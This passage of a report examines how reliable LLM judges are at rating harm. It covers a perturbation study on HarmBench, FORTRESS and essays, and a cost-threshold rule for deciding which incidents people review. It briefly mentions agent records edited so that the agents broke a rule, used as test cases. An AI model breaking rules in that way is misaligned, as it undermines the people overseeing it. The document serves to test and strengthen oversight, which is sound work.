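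The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. HarmBench and FORTRESS, a set of questions about threats to public safety, mostly required yes-or-no ratings. The third set was school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the text | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | 68.2 | 83.3 | 37.5 |
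| Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation (three tests) | 50.0–61.7 | 72.5–82.5 | 35.0–52.5 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 71.7 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Longer, same content | 76.7 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| Shorter, same content | – | 72.5 | 47.5 |
| Rewritten so that the correct rating changes | 63.3 | 50.0 | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes do more damage than wording changes, except on FORTRESS. When the results are compared with the first row, only those for HarmBench clearly support this. On FORTRESS, new wording lowered accuracy by 26 points and formatting by at most 11. On the essays, the judges did so badly with unchanged text that they scored higher on most of the altered versions. Each test used only about ten items, so one item can move a judge's result by about ten points. The experiment is stronger evidence that judges need testing than that any particular change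 is the most dangerous.

The essay results also have a weakness for ordinal scales, because the software compares each rating with the correct one. A judge that always rates one level too low fails every test, even if format changes never affect its ratings. Claude's scores for the unchanged essays correlated at 0.94 with the correct scores but differed from them by 0.9 levels on average, which looks more like an offset than instability. A harm team should also compare each new rating with the judge's own rating of the original text, and subtract the changes that occur when the judge rates the same text twice.

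Artificial cases can overstate a judge's accuracy. The judges were right on 68.0% of new essays that a model had written to deserve particular scores, but on only 37.5% of unchanged real essays.

The last row of the table may be the most important for rating harm. On FORTRESS, the judges were right only half the time after a rewrite meant to reverse the correct rating. A judge that gave every incident a 2 would pass every test that changes only irrelevant details, so the company also needs versions in which the harm changes. For example, if the tax office refuses to return the $15,000 in incident F, the rating should rise from 2 to 4.

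People should check the altered cases. Dev and colleagues also edited records of AI agents so that the agents broke a rule, and people had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records. In a financial case, a paraphrase that turns "$990" into "about $1,000" could change the harm level. To test the effect of length, *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences already in the text. This adds no new facts, whereas a longer explanation might give the judge a legitimate reason to change its rating.

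### Which cases should a person see?

If a company has people review only the incidents that the judge rates 4 or 5, they will not see the serious cases that the judge rates too low. Missing a serious case is usually far worse than doing an unnecessary review.

Let p be the chance that experts would rate an incident 4 or 5, L the loss if nobody notices it in time, and c the cost of a review. If a review would prevent the loss, it is worth doing when p is greater than c/L. For example, if a review costs $50 and the loss would be $20,000 (both illustrative), any incident with more than a 0.25% chance of being rated 4 or 5 is worth reviewing.

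The company can estimate p for each level the judge assigns by checking a random sample of incidents at that level. It can't use the reference set for this, because that set deliberately overrepresents serious cases.

| Judge's level | Incidents a month (illustrative) | Chance that experts would give 4 or 5 (illustrative) | Expected loss per incident without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.1% | $20 |
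| 2 | 150 | 1% | $200 |
| 3 | 40 | 15% | $3,000 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 | 80% | $16,000 |

The company should review everything from level 2 up, which is 200 incidents a month at a cost of $10,000. This would catch about 15 or 16 serious cases. A cut-off at level 4 would catch eight and miss about as many.

The weak point is the 0.1% for level 1. If the company checks 300 of these incidents and finds nothing serious, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would justify reviewing them all. Lowering that upper limit to 0.25% would take about 1,200 checks without a serious case, or a year at 100 random checks a month (illustrative).

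Some incidents should go to a person whatever the judge's rating of actual harm:

- the potential harm is level 5, as in the teacher's case
- more than 1,000 people lost money (illustrative)
- the report leaves out a fact that decides the level
- two judges, or two runs of one judge, fall on different sides of the cut-off

Agreement between models isn't a reason to skip the random checks, since models from different companies can share the same blind spots.

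A person's rating may also be wrong, so more than one person should rate the most serious cases. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* describes a similar procedure for prescribing errors in children. Researchers first scored potential harm and reviewed the records of patients with errors at level 3 or above. A panel including a pediatrician, a nurse and a pharmacist then judged the actual harm in the remaining cases and, separately, how likely it was that the error had caused it. The panel met 12 times, and the researchers call the process laborious. Most companies could use it for only a few cases. When such a panel disagrees because the rubric is unclear, the case should be added to the list for the next version. When its members agree on the facts but disagree about how bad the harm was, the record should keep both ratings.

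The choice of L affects all of this more than any statistic does. If the company counts only the compensation it might have to pay, say $2,000 (illustrative), the threshold for review rises to 2.5% and it stops reviewing level 2. If it counts the user's loss instead, the threshold stays low. The people who write the rubric shouldn't make that choice alone, particularly if they work for the company that pays for the reviews.
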